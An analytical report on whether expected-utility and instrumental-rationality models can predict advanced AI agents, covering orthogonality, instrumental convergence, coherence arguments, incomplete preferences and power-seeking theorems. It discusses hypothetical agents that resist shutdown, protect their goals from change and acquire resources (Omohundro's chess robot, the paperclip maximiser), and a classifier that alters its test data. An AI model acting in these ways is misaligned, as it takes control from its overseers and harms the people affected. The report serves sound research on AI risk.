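# The limits of instrumental rationality as a model for predicting advanced AI agents

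## What is instrumental rationality, and why is it used to predict AI agents?

Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing effective means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Philosophers treat it as one part of practical rationality, which concerns decisions and actions, and some have thought it is the only part. Economists have long based theories of consumer choice on it. Since about 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have also used it to predict the behaviour of AI agents that nobody has built yet. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, roughly defines such an agent as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals. Much of the case that advanced agents would be dangerous rests on predictions of this kind.

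### Means and ends

The philosopher Jonathan Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for this person to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing, whether or not quitting is a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) retells a pair of cases from Immanuel Kant that make the same point. A doctor who will not take the step needed to cure a patient is irrational in the same way as a poisoner who will not take the step needed to kill a victim.

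A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. The ex-smoker may want health for its own sake and avoid the tobacconist only to stay healthy. A goal can be both final and instrumental. Most people want to stay alive for its own sake, and they also need to stay alive to do anything else.

Agents usually have more than one end, which makes their choices harder to predict. Way points out that flying may be the best means of getting from London to Paris, but a slower route may be the rational choice if it passes the homes of friends. An observer who knew only that the traveller wanted to reach Paris would wrongly predict a flight.

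The distinction between reasoning and wanting goes back to David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason discovers truths and connections between causes and effects. A merchant adds up accounts to find out what sum will pay a debt, but the total would not move the merchant to act if the debt did not already matter to him. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought a passion could be unreasonable only if it rested on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chose means that were not enough for the end. He therefore held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

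Hume probably did not hold the view now called "Humean", on which instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hume found fault only with the false belief behind a choice, never with the choice itself, which is why many scholars read the *Treatise* as sceptical about practical reason altogether. John Broome offers a counterexample in which a guest in a burning hotel wants to live and knows that the window is the only way out, but sits on the sill singing until the flames arrive. The guest is plainly irrational despite having no false belief. Modern accounts therefore add a requirement that Hume may have rejected, that intentions and beliefs about means should fit together. They keep Hume's idea that ends come from somewhere other than reasoning about means. This leaves out what Max Weber called value rationality, which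 is acting on a value for its own sake whatever the prospects of success.

### Expected utility

People seldom know for certain what their actions will lead to. Expected utility theory is the usual way of making instrumental rationality precise under uncertainty. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, which measures how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is then the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

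EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o, and P(o) is the probability of o if the agent performs act A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
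| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Now suppose the walker minds the rain less, and the utilities are 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free. The order of preference has not changed, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A forecaster who knew the odds of rain and the order of the walker's preferences, but not their strength, could not predict what the walker would do.

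An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility is a maximiser. Maximisers need not be selfish. A parent who would rather die than let a child die can be one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility is still the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, although it has well-known difficulties with infinite values, imprecise probabilities, risk aversion and goods that share no common scale. Most formal work on AI agents also assumes it. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption about what instrumental rationality requires, not about what the agent wants, since a maximiser can rank final outcomes in any order.

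### Agents without a track record

People usually predict an agent's behaviour from its past behaviour. When an agent is of a kind not yet observed, they have little to go on and tend to assume that it will be like them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by warning against this. Human minds form a small cluster in the space of all possible minds, and even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close together within it. Bostrom borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: old science-fiction magazine covers showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though a giant insect would find human women attractive. Because such an alien would have evolved, one might still guess that it cared about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only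 final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom nevertheless thinks it is possible to predict even a superintelligence, an agent that reasons far better than any human, and he gives three reasons.

Bostrom gives three grounds for predicting what an AI agent will pursue. The first is the designers' competence. If they can build an agent that stably pursues the goal they set, then anyone who knows the designers and their intentions can predict that the agent will pursue that goal. The second is inheritance. A digital mind copied in detail from a human brain might keep that person's motives, although Bostrom cautions that the copying, or later enhancement, could easily corrupt them. The third is what he calls convergent instrumental reasons. Some things are useful for so many final goals,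 in so many situations, that an agent will probably have reason to seek them whatever its final goal is.

This last ground, convergent reasons, has drawn the most attention, partly because the other two are limited. Predicting from design assumes that the designers succeed, which people who worry about advanced AI doubt. Predicting from inheritance, as Bostrom describes it, covers only copies of human brains. Today's language models, which learn from human writing and then receive further training from their developers, fall somewhere between the two, a case the 2012 list does not cover. Convergent reasons require neither a successful designer nor a human original. Unusually for a forecasting method, they are also supposed to work better as the agent becomes more capable, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals and to act on it. The method is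 therefore meant to work best for the agents we have the least experience with.

### Orthogonality

The argument depends on two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent.

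By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly what this section has called instrumental rationality: how well an agent predicts, plans and finds the means to its ends. If the word also covered caring about the right things, his orthogonality thesis would be false by definition. The narrow sense allows an intelligent agent to have very strange preferences. Derek Parfit imagined a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who minds future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be a superb planner. The same reply works against someone who believes that some moral facts motivate every fully rational agent, because a machine might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts.

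Hume's separation of belief and desire supports the thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent without a desire, the agent might have desires strong enough to override that motivation, or might become very intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom concedes some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long.

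Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and values are possible, and it gives no probabilities for them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls stories about a machine turning the Earth into paperclips "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Even if the two tend to develop together, the thesis would survive, because a rare combination is still possible. But a forecast is about the agents that people will actually build, so it would matter a great deal if some combinations hardly ever occurred. The thesis does remove one reason for optimism, the hope that a clever enough machine must turn out benevolent.

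### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many agents will pursue certain instrumental goals, such as survival or resources, because those goals serve most final goals. Bostrom named the thesis, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them (Omohundro, 2007).

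*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript Omohundro later posted of his conference talk, uses a deliberately tame example: a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If the robot can alter its own software, it has a strong reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm would improve all its future play. But a careless change might alter its goal, which would be a disaster judged by its current goal, so it also has reason to work out exactly what that goal is and protect it. It has reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess, and to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because they all help it play. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting others along the way. Omohundro sums up by saying that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

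Bostrom's list is much the same: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He prefers not to call these drives, because the word suggests an urge like those people feel. For example, nobody would say that adults have a drive to file tax returns, though most file them to avoid trouble.

The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, which Tarsney traces to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Its only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. There would be fewer if it were switched off or if someone changed its goal to minimising paperclips, so it resists both. It also has reason to acquire matter, because more matter means more paperclips. Human beings are made of matter and might try to stop it, so it has reason to harm them even if it doesn't hate them.

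Giving an agent a more modest goal may not stop it from acquiring resources. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is less useful than the last, but a maximiser with no better use for its resources will keep checking and keep acquiring the means to do so.

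Bostrom qualifies this argument more than summaries usually convey. An agent might rewrite one of its own final goals so that others will trust it in a bargain. It might prefer to know less when knowledge is hard to get or store. Resources may not be worth the effort of acquiring them for an agent without advanced technology, or for one that arrives after its competitors have taken everything. Even where the convergent reasons hold, Bostrom thinks we can predict that the agent will pursue these instrumental goals, but he does not claim to know which actions it will take to reach them, since a superintelligence could find plans that would never occur to a human.

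The thesis has become a common starting point for research on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats it as part of a "standard model" in the field. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the thesis, including several mathematical theorems about power, do not establish convergence in the strong form that arguments for catastrophe need. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but suspects that the idea may predict less than its advocates hope.

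### A standard, a description and a forecast

Years after the chess talk, Omohundro (2016) condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play once it is turned off, so it should try to stop anyone from turning it off. "So chess robots should be self-protective", he concluded. In the talk, he had said that the robot *will* resist, and also that a self-improving system will come to represent its goals explicitly as a utility function. These claims are about what a robot should do, what it will do, and how it works internally, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

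The model can be used in three ways. It can be a standard for judging whether an act was the best means to the agent's ends, given what the agent believed. It can describe the process by which an agent decides. It can also be a tool for predicting choices, in which case it only has to get the choices right, whatever process produces them. The human case shows that the model can fail in one of these uses without failing in the others. Expected utility theory makes wrong predictions about people in many real situations, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, that does not settle whether people ought to choose by it. People can also choose well without calculating anything. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, observes that the theory could be right as a test of rational action and still be bad advice, if most people miscalculate and would do better with rules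 of thumb.

Bostrom's one-sentence statement of instrumental convergence derives a forecast of what agents are likely to do from a standard for what would be good for them to do. He claims that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. This inference assumes that intelligent agents tend to see what would serve their goals and do it. That assumption is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about the systems people end up building, and it may hold to a greater or lesser degree.

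Bostrom uses instrumental rationality because he considers it the most relevant concept for "trying to figure out what different kinds of systems would do". From here on, this report also focuses mainly on prediction. The model could predict behavior badly and still be a sound standard for making choices, and it could predict well even if no AI system contained anything like a utility function.

Thoma notes that predicting a choice from expected utility requires knowing enough about the agent's preferences and the probabilities it assigns. In the umbrella case, even knowing the full order of the walker's preferences was not enough. With a novel agent, the forecaster may not know the order either. Convergent reasons are meant to substitute for the missing information, and how well they can do so depends on how many of the agent's possible goals favour the same means.

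## Must a capable agent act like an expected-utility maximiser?

Forecasts based on convergent reasons usually treat the agent as an expected-utility maximiser. The main reason to expect a capable agent to be one is the coherence argument, which Omohundro put forward in 2007 and Yudkowsky later developed. It starts from the claim that an agent that is not a maximiser can end up with something it likes less than what it could have had. Decision theorists call a strategy that leads to this outcome dominated. On this argument, a very capable agent would avoid dominated strategies, so it would behave like a maximiser, whatever its goals.

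If the argument worked, forecasters would have a precise mathematical model of agents that nobody has observed, and would only have to assume that those agents are not foolish.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematics behind the argument is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery, in this sense, is any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. The theorem uses four axioms:

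- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the odds of A are good enough, and keep B when they are bad enough.
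- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if an observer could assign a utility to every outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The observer derives these utilities from the agent's own preferences. Suppose the agent prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a carrot, and the observer sets the apple's utility at 1 and the carrot's at 0. If the agent is indifferent between a banana for sure and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the apple and a 30 per cent chance of the carrot, the banana's utility is 0.7. The agent does not have to calculate anything, because the theorem only establishes that it chooses as if it did.

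Loss does not appear in the theorem, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a capable agent would satisfy the axioms. People who think a capable agent would satisfy them usually appeal to money pumps.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots, and will pay a penny for each swap. It starts with an apple and 100 pence.

| Trade | Fruit in hand | Pence left |
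|---|---|---|
| None yet | apple | 100 |
| Apple and 1p for a banana | banana | 99 |
| Banana and 1p for a carrot | carrot | 98 |
| Carrot and 1p for an apple | apple | 97 |

The agent has the apple again but has lost three pence. After 33 such rounds, it has an apple and one penny. No utility function fits these preferences, because the banana would need a higher utility than the apple, the carrot a higher utility than the banana, and the apple a higher utility than the carrot.

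This agent loses because it is not a maximiser, and the coherence argument requires every non-maximiser to lose in this way. Many writers on AI safety have said that theorems establish this. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems they cite and found that none does. Several, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, start from axioms and do not involve loss. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, from sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

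Some readers disliked Thornley's title, and one compared it to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions do not always hold. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but it does not affect the argument. Showing that agents who violate the axioms incur needless losses requires money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how agents choose. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives such arguments for all four axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so Thornley concentrates on completeness.

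### Incomplete preferences

An agent that always ends up choosing when given two options can still have incomplete preferences, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone offered two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, and would prefer either pot if it had an extra dollar. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences and cannot be an expected-utility maximiser. The album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, yet the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. Philosophers disagree about why values might resist comparison like this, but the formal argument only requires that an agent could choose this way.

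Such an agent seems open to a money pump. Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg less one dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B. It starts with the egg. A trader offers the album in exchange, and the agent may accept because it has no preference between the two. The trader then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar, and the agent may accept for the same reason. It now has A-minus, although it could have kept A.

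The agent may make both trades, but its preferences do not require it to. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. When the agent took the album, it turned down A. It likes A-minus less than A, so under this rule it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. It has lost nothing by its own standards and has not acted against its preferences, because it never preferred A or A-minus to the album.

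According to Thornley, this rule defeats every money pump against completeness and never requires the agent to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent would not give up A if everything it could get afterwards were worse than A, so the rule always leaves it at least one option. The rule also never permits an option C while forbidding an option D that the agent prefers to C. If the rule forbids D, the agent must prefer A to D, so by transitivity it also prefers A to C, and the rule forbids C as well.

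The alignment researcher John Wentworth had suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers. That blocks the pump above, but the agent would refuse to swap A for B even when it could go on to swap B for an improved version of A. Thornley's own rule had to be amended after a reader pointed out that it didn't account for luck. Someone who chooses a lottery ticket over ten dollars and loses should still accept nine dollars afterwards. The amended rule therefore applies only when no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option.

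Real agents seldom know every offer they will receive, so the assumption of foresight is demanding. Thornley has said that he is now less convinced the assumption is reasonable when predicting advanced AI. He allows that without foresight there may be a working money pump for transitivity. But a maximiser that lacks foresight can also lose out, for example by turning down A because it expects something better and then finding that only worse options remain. Thornley attributes such losses to the agent's beliefs, not to the structure of its preferences.

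### Yudkowsky's demand for an example

In the discussion of Thornley's post, Yudkowsky asked for an agent that was "incoherent yet not dominated", and wanted to know what it would do in particular situations. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* quotes his request for such an agent and tries to meet it. Yudkowsky suspected that Thornley's case resembled pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it does not want anything. Thornley answered that a rock is the wrong comparison because it can be described as indifferent between everything, and those preferences are complete.

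Another reader gave a better example, in which an agent follows Thornley's rule and prefers one basket of fruit to another only if the first has at least as many apples, at least as many bananas, and more of one of them. The agent starts with three apples and two bananas. Someone offers it two apples and three bananas, which it does not rank against its own basket, and it accepts. It is then offered three apples and one banana. It does not rank this against its new basket either, but it refuses because the offer is worse than the basket it gave up. It ends with two apples and three bananas, and it never had the chance to get a basket it preferred to that one.

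This meets the demand as Yudkowsky put it, because the agent acts on its wants and avoids needless loss, yet its preferences do not fit any utility function. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* gives a less convincing example, in which a scientist searches for alien life out of love of discovery, although the result could be anything from a Nobel prize to an invasion. But a maximiser could also value the search itself, and uncertainty about outcomes is different from a gap in one's preferences.

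However, we can learn little about powerful AI from a small fruit trader, and one critic had asked for an example of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Readers suggested that a system might have incomplete preferences because ranking everything takes too much computation, or because it learned its values from people, whose own preferences are incomplete. They also suggested a system that does nothing whenever it meets a situation unlike its training. These designs are plausible, but nobody in the discussion pointed to a working one.

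Another argument is that gaps in the agent's preferences will close over time. Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has chosen A over B must later refuse anything worse than B, so to an outside observer it appears to prefer A to those things. Thornley accepts that after a wide enough variety of choices, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete. But after a single choice, the agent may still have no preference between A and an improved version of B, and closing every gap this way might take a very long time or never happen. The rule also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, which a maximiser need not do. This extra requirement could matter under strong pressure for efficiency.

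### Would AI agents avoid exploitation?

Even if violating any of the axioms did expose an agent to a money pump, a forecaster would still need to know whether AI agents would be built or trained to avoid money pumps. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales doubts that they would avoid them completely. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to predict behaviour, and he thinks the coherence argument first fails at continuity.

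An agent violates continuity if it prefers A to B and B to C, but will not give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It would pay a penny to remove a one-in-ten risk of C, and also to remove a one-in-a-million risk. That seems excessive, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because the payment does reduce the agent's risk. Bales imagines an AI system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. Such a system might behave this way, and it is hard to see why its designers or competitors would force it to stop.

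The argument that AI systems would avoid exploitation relies on the effort to make them capable. Developers work to improve them, the market rewards the better ones, and AI increasingly helps with the work. If being exploitable makes an agent less competent, this effort should make agents less exploitable. Bales accepts this tendency but doubts that it would eliminate exploitability. Company boards face strong competitive pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce the cyclic preferences that a money pump exploits. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards still use majority vote, presumably because few outsiders can profit from the cycle or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

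Bales thinks the benefits of perfect consistency are smaller than they look. A money pump costs an agent nothing unless someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade, or unless events happen to lead it through the same sequence of choices. An adversary who cannot use a money pump can still use fraud, threats or superior knowledge of the market. Meanwhile, consistency has costs:

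- Effort spent on making preferences consistent could have gone into something more useful, such as a better understanding of finance.
- Maximising expected utility over a finely detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable, so a real system has to approximate it or work with a coarser picture.
- An agent that designs its successor may not want to remove a cycle from its own preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor might pay to get A instead of C, which the original agent would regard as paying for something worse.

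Bales concludes that optimisation will push AI agents towards behaving like maximisers, especially in situations they often meet and where they risk exploitation. This prediction is still useful, because an agent that nobody could exploit in ordinary dealings might be hard to distinguish from a maximiser in those dealings. But it is weaker than the original claim, and it is least informative about behaviour in rare or unfamiliar situations, which matters most for forecasts about novel agents.

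### Any behaviour maximises something

Proving that advanced AI agents would be utility maximisers would not be enough to predict what they do. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, every agent maximises the function that assigns utility 1 to the entire history of what that agent does and 0 to every other history. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives its particular sequence of twitches the top score.

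The same trick works for the fruit trader who lost three pence. Bales describes the trader as preferring a banana to an apple at the first trade, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. On this description there is no cycle, and the trader paid three pence for a sequence of fruit that it wanted. Thornley makes a similar point about someone who pays to go round a circle of ice-cream flavours. The payments are a waste if the person cares about flavours, but not if they care about the sequence of trades. We therefore can't predict whether an agent will change its behaviour without assuming something about what its preferences concern.

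Even *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a critical reply to Shah, accepts the argument as technically sound. The argument is a serious problem for forecasts based on instrumental convergence, because those forecasts depend on which utility function the agent has. At least two utility functions fit everything the twitching robot has done so far. One rewards only the exact movements it has been making, which gives it no use for extra resources. The other rewards the total number of twitches from now on, which gives it reason to obtain spare parts and prevent anyone from switching it off.

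The claim that an agent maximises expected utility is informative only if we restrict the utility functions it might have. Bales adds that we must restrict its beliefs too, since strange enough beliefs can also make any act look reasonable. He suggests that research on today's AI systems might reveal what kinds of goals their successors will have, or that successful agents might tend to have simple goals. An agent with a goal such as winning as many chess games as possible, anywhere and at any time, would again have the convergent reasons to survive and acquire resources. But forecasters would then need to know something about the agent's goals from the outset, which the coherence argument had seemed to make unnecessary.

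### Training, competition and convergent rationality

Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that training supplies the missing restriction on utility functions. Developers usually reward AI agents for results, such as a program that runs or a game that ends in a win. An agent that goes round in circles wastes time and scores worse, so training tends to remove that behaviour. An agent that cared only about some peculiar sequence of its own actions would also score badly, and developers would train it further or discard it. Competition would continue this selection after release. On this view, Shah's bizarre utility functions are possible but will seldom describe the systems people keep.

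The strongest version of the case claims less than the original argument. Grace (2021) defends a view of this kind in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that coherence pushes agents towards pursuing goals but doesn't guarantee that they will. The strength of that push depends on how much an agent loses by being incoherent. Training should remove a preference cycle that loses money on every round. It puts much less pressure on a preferential gap if the agent already follows a rule that prevents the gap from causing losses.

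So far, the pressure has come from people who choose what to reward and which systems to keep. A more ambitious claim is that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, even if nobody designs them to. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, calls this the convergent rationality thesis. He illustrates it with a program that learns to classify data as accurately as possible. Some of the data is ambiguous, so the program cannot reach 100 per cent accuracy through better predictions alone. It could do so by changing the test data so that every example belonged to one class. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs do not do this even when they can. On a strong version of the thesis, a sufficiently capable program under enough pressure would start changing the data.

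Krueger suspects that this version is wrong. Designers can make a system short-sighted or build a faulty model of the world into it, and the system may lack the reasoning that would lead it to remove the fault. Perhaps only agents that are already fairly rational would improve themselves. He takes more seriously the idea that, for a complex enough task, the simplest solution training can find may be a program that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, even though nobody designed it to.

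One small result counts in favour of the thesis. OpenAI researchers trained simulated robots whose control program had no internal memory, and came to believe that some of them got around this limit by storing information in the positions of their arms. But the training rewarded good movement, so the result shows only that agents can get around a limit when doing so earns reward, not that they generally tend towards rationality. Stronger evidence would be systems that kept becoming more consistent and far-sighted as they became more capable, even where training did not reward it. If built-in limits such as short-sightedness remained stable as capability grew, that would count against the thesis. Experiments on the coherence of language models also bear on this question.

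The risk does not depend entirely on whether capable agents must act like expected-utility maximisers, because people may build goal-directed agents on purpose. In the comments on Krueger's post, Shah says he expects such agents mainly because people want AI to help them achieve things, and building systems that pursue goals is the best-understood way to get that help. He also cites Google Maps as proof that useful planning does not require a goal-directed agent, since it plans routes without pursuing anything. Another commenter, Abram Demski, thinks that even a one per cent chance that the thesis is true should affect safety plans, and that ruling it out should take much stronger evidence than raising it as a concern. Krueger agrees with most of this but warns against taking comfort if the thesis turns out to be false, because an AI system could outcompete people despite having many biases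 that it never corrects.

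## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

Suppose an agent is a maximiser with unknown goals, and it must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single end state. The right door leads to a room with three more doors, each leading to a different end state, and the agent can choose any of them. To represent our ignorance of its goals, we draw a value for each of the four end states independently from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best of the four. Three of them are behind the right door, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4.

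This calculation depends on the number of end states behind each door, not on what the agent's goals are. With one on the left and n on the right, the chance of going right is n/(n + 1). The result therefore changes with what counts as a separate end state. If there were still three end states on the right, but the agent could choose among five on the left and might care which one it reached, it would go left five times in eight. Formal work on instrumental convergence largely extends this kind of count to richer settings, and much of the disagreement is about how to sample the goals and what to count.

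### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known extension. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by rewarding them. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and its current state and chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward. The paper uses optimal policies as a model of highly intelligent agents.

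They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s) be the total that an optimal agent can expect from state s under a reward function R. The power of s is an average over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in its current state. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, which keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If we draw the rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can settle in either of two places, the state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three places the power is 3/4, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

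These figures depend on the distribution from which we draw reward functions. If we considered only goals that reward being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. To avoid choosing a distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way. They say that going right is optimal for "most" reward functions if, within every such set of shuffles, at least as many make right strictly better as make left strictly better.

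The proof pairs each shuffle that favours left with its own shuffle that favours right. It assumes that everything the agent could do after going left has a counterpart among the things it could do after going right. If a shuffle makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts gives a shuffle that makes right strictly better. At least as many shuffles therefore favour right as favour left, and if the right side also contains something extra worth having, more can favour right. In the two-door case, of the four goals that reward a single end state, one sends the agent left and three send it right.

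The main theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward (γ = 1). For most reward functions, such an agent ends up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes, where "larger" means that one set contains a copy of the other. These agents therefore tend not to stay in any one state forever. Researchers often model shutdown as a state the agent can't leave, and in those models the agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In one position, going left means dying at once, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring.

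The theorem predicts where an agent will end up, but not necessarily that it will move to the most powerful position on the way. In a small example from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, while going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, so a forecast based on power alone would be wrong two times out of three. The northern state gives access to everything the other one does and a little more, but going there is a detour for an agent that does not want the extra.

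Under this definition, an agent's power also includes options it could never find. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore sketch a second measure, which averages over the best policies the agent actually knows. An agent can gain this kind of power by learning more, without moving. The two measures can rank positions differently, because a position with more options may be worse for an agent that has not discovered the actions leading to them.

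Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The results cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They also give equal weight to every permutation of a reward function, although designers try to write good reward functions rather than picking them at random. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from optimal policies to many other decision rules, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend it to trained agents under simplifying assumptions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* disputes that such theorems support forecasts of catastrophe.

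### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney removes the assumption that an agent's goals consist of rewards added up over time. In Tarsney's model, the agent moves through a decision tree with choice points, chance points and a finite number of final outcomes, at least three. Its utility function can rank those outcomes in any way. From each position in the tree, the agent can bring about certain lotteries over those outcomes, and a maximiser chooses the position whose best lottery has the highest expected utility. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

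Tarsney represents a forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goals by drawing the agent's utility function at random under three conditions. First, no outcome gets special treatment, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function. Second, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero. Third, the agent almost certainly does not value all outcomes equally. The utilities need not be independent of each other or spread evenly between 0 and 1, so these conditions are weaker than the assumptions behind the two-door count.

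A goal can then be convergent in three strengths. Suppose the agent chooses between two positions, and one of them ranks higher in power.

- **Weak convergence:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other.
- **Strict convergence:** the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- **Absolute convergence:** the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

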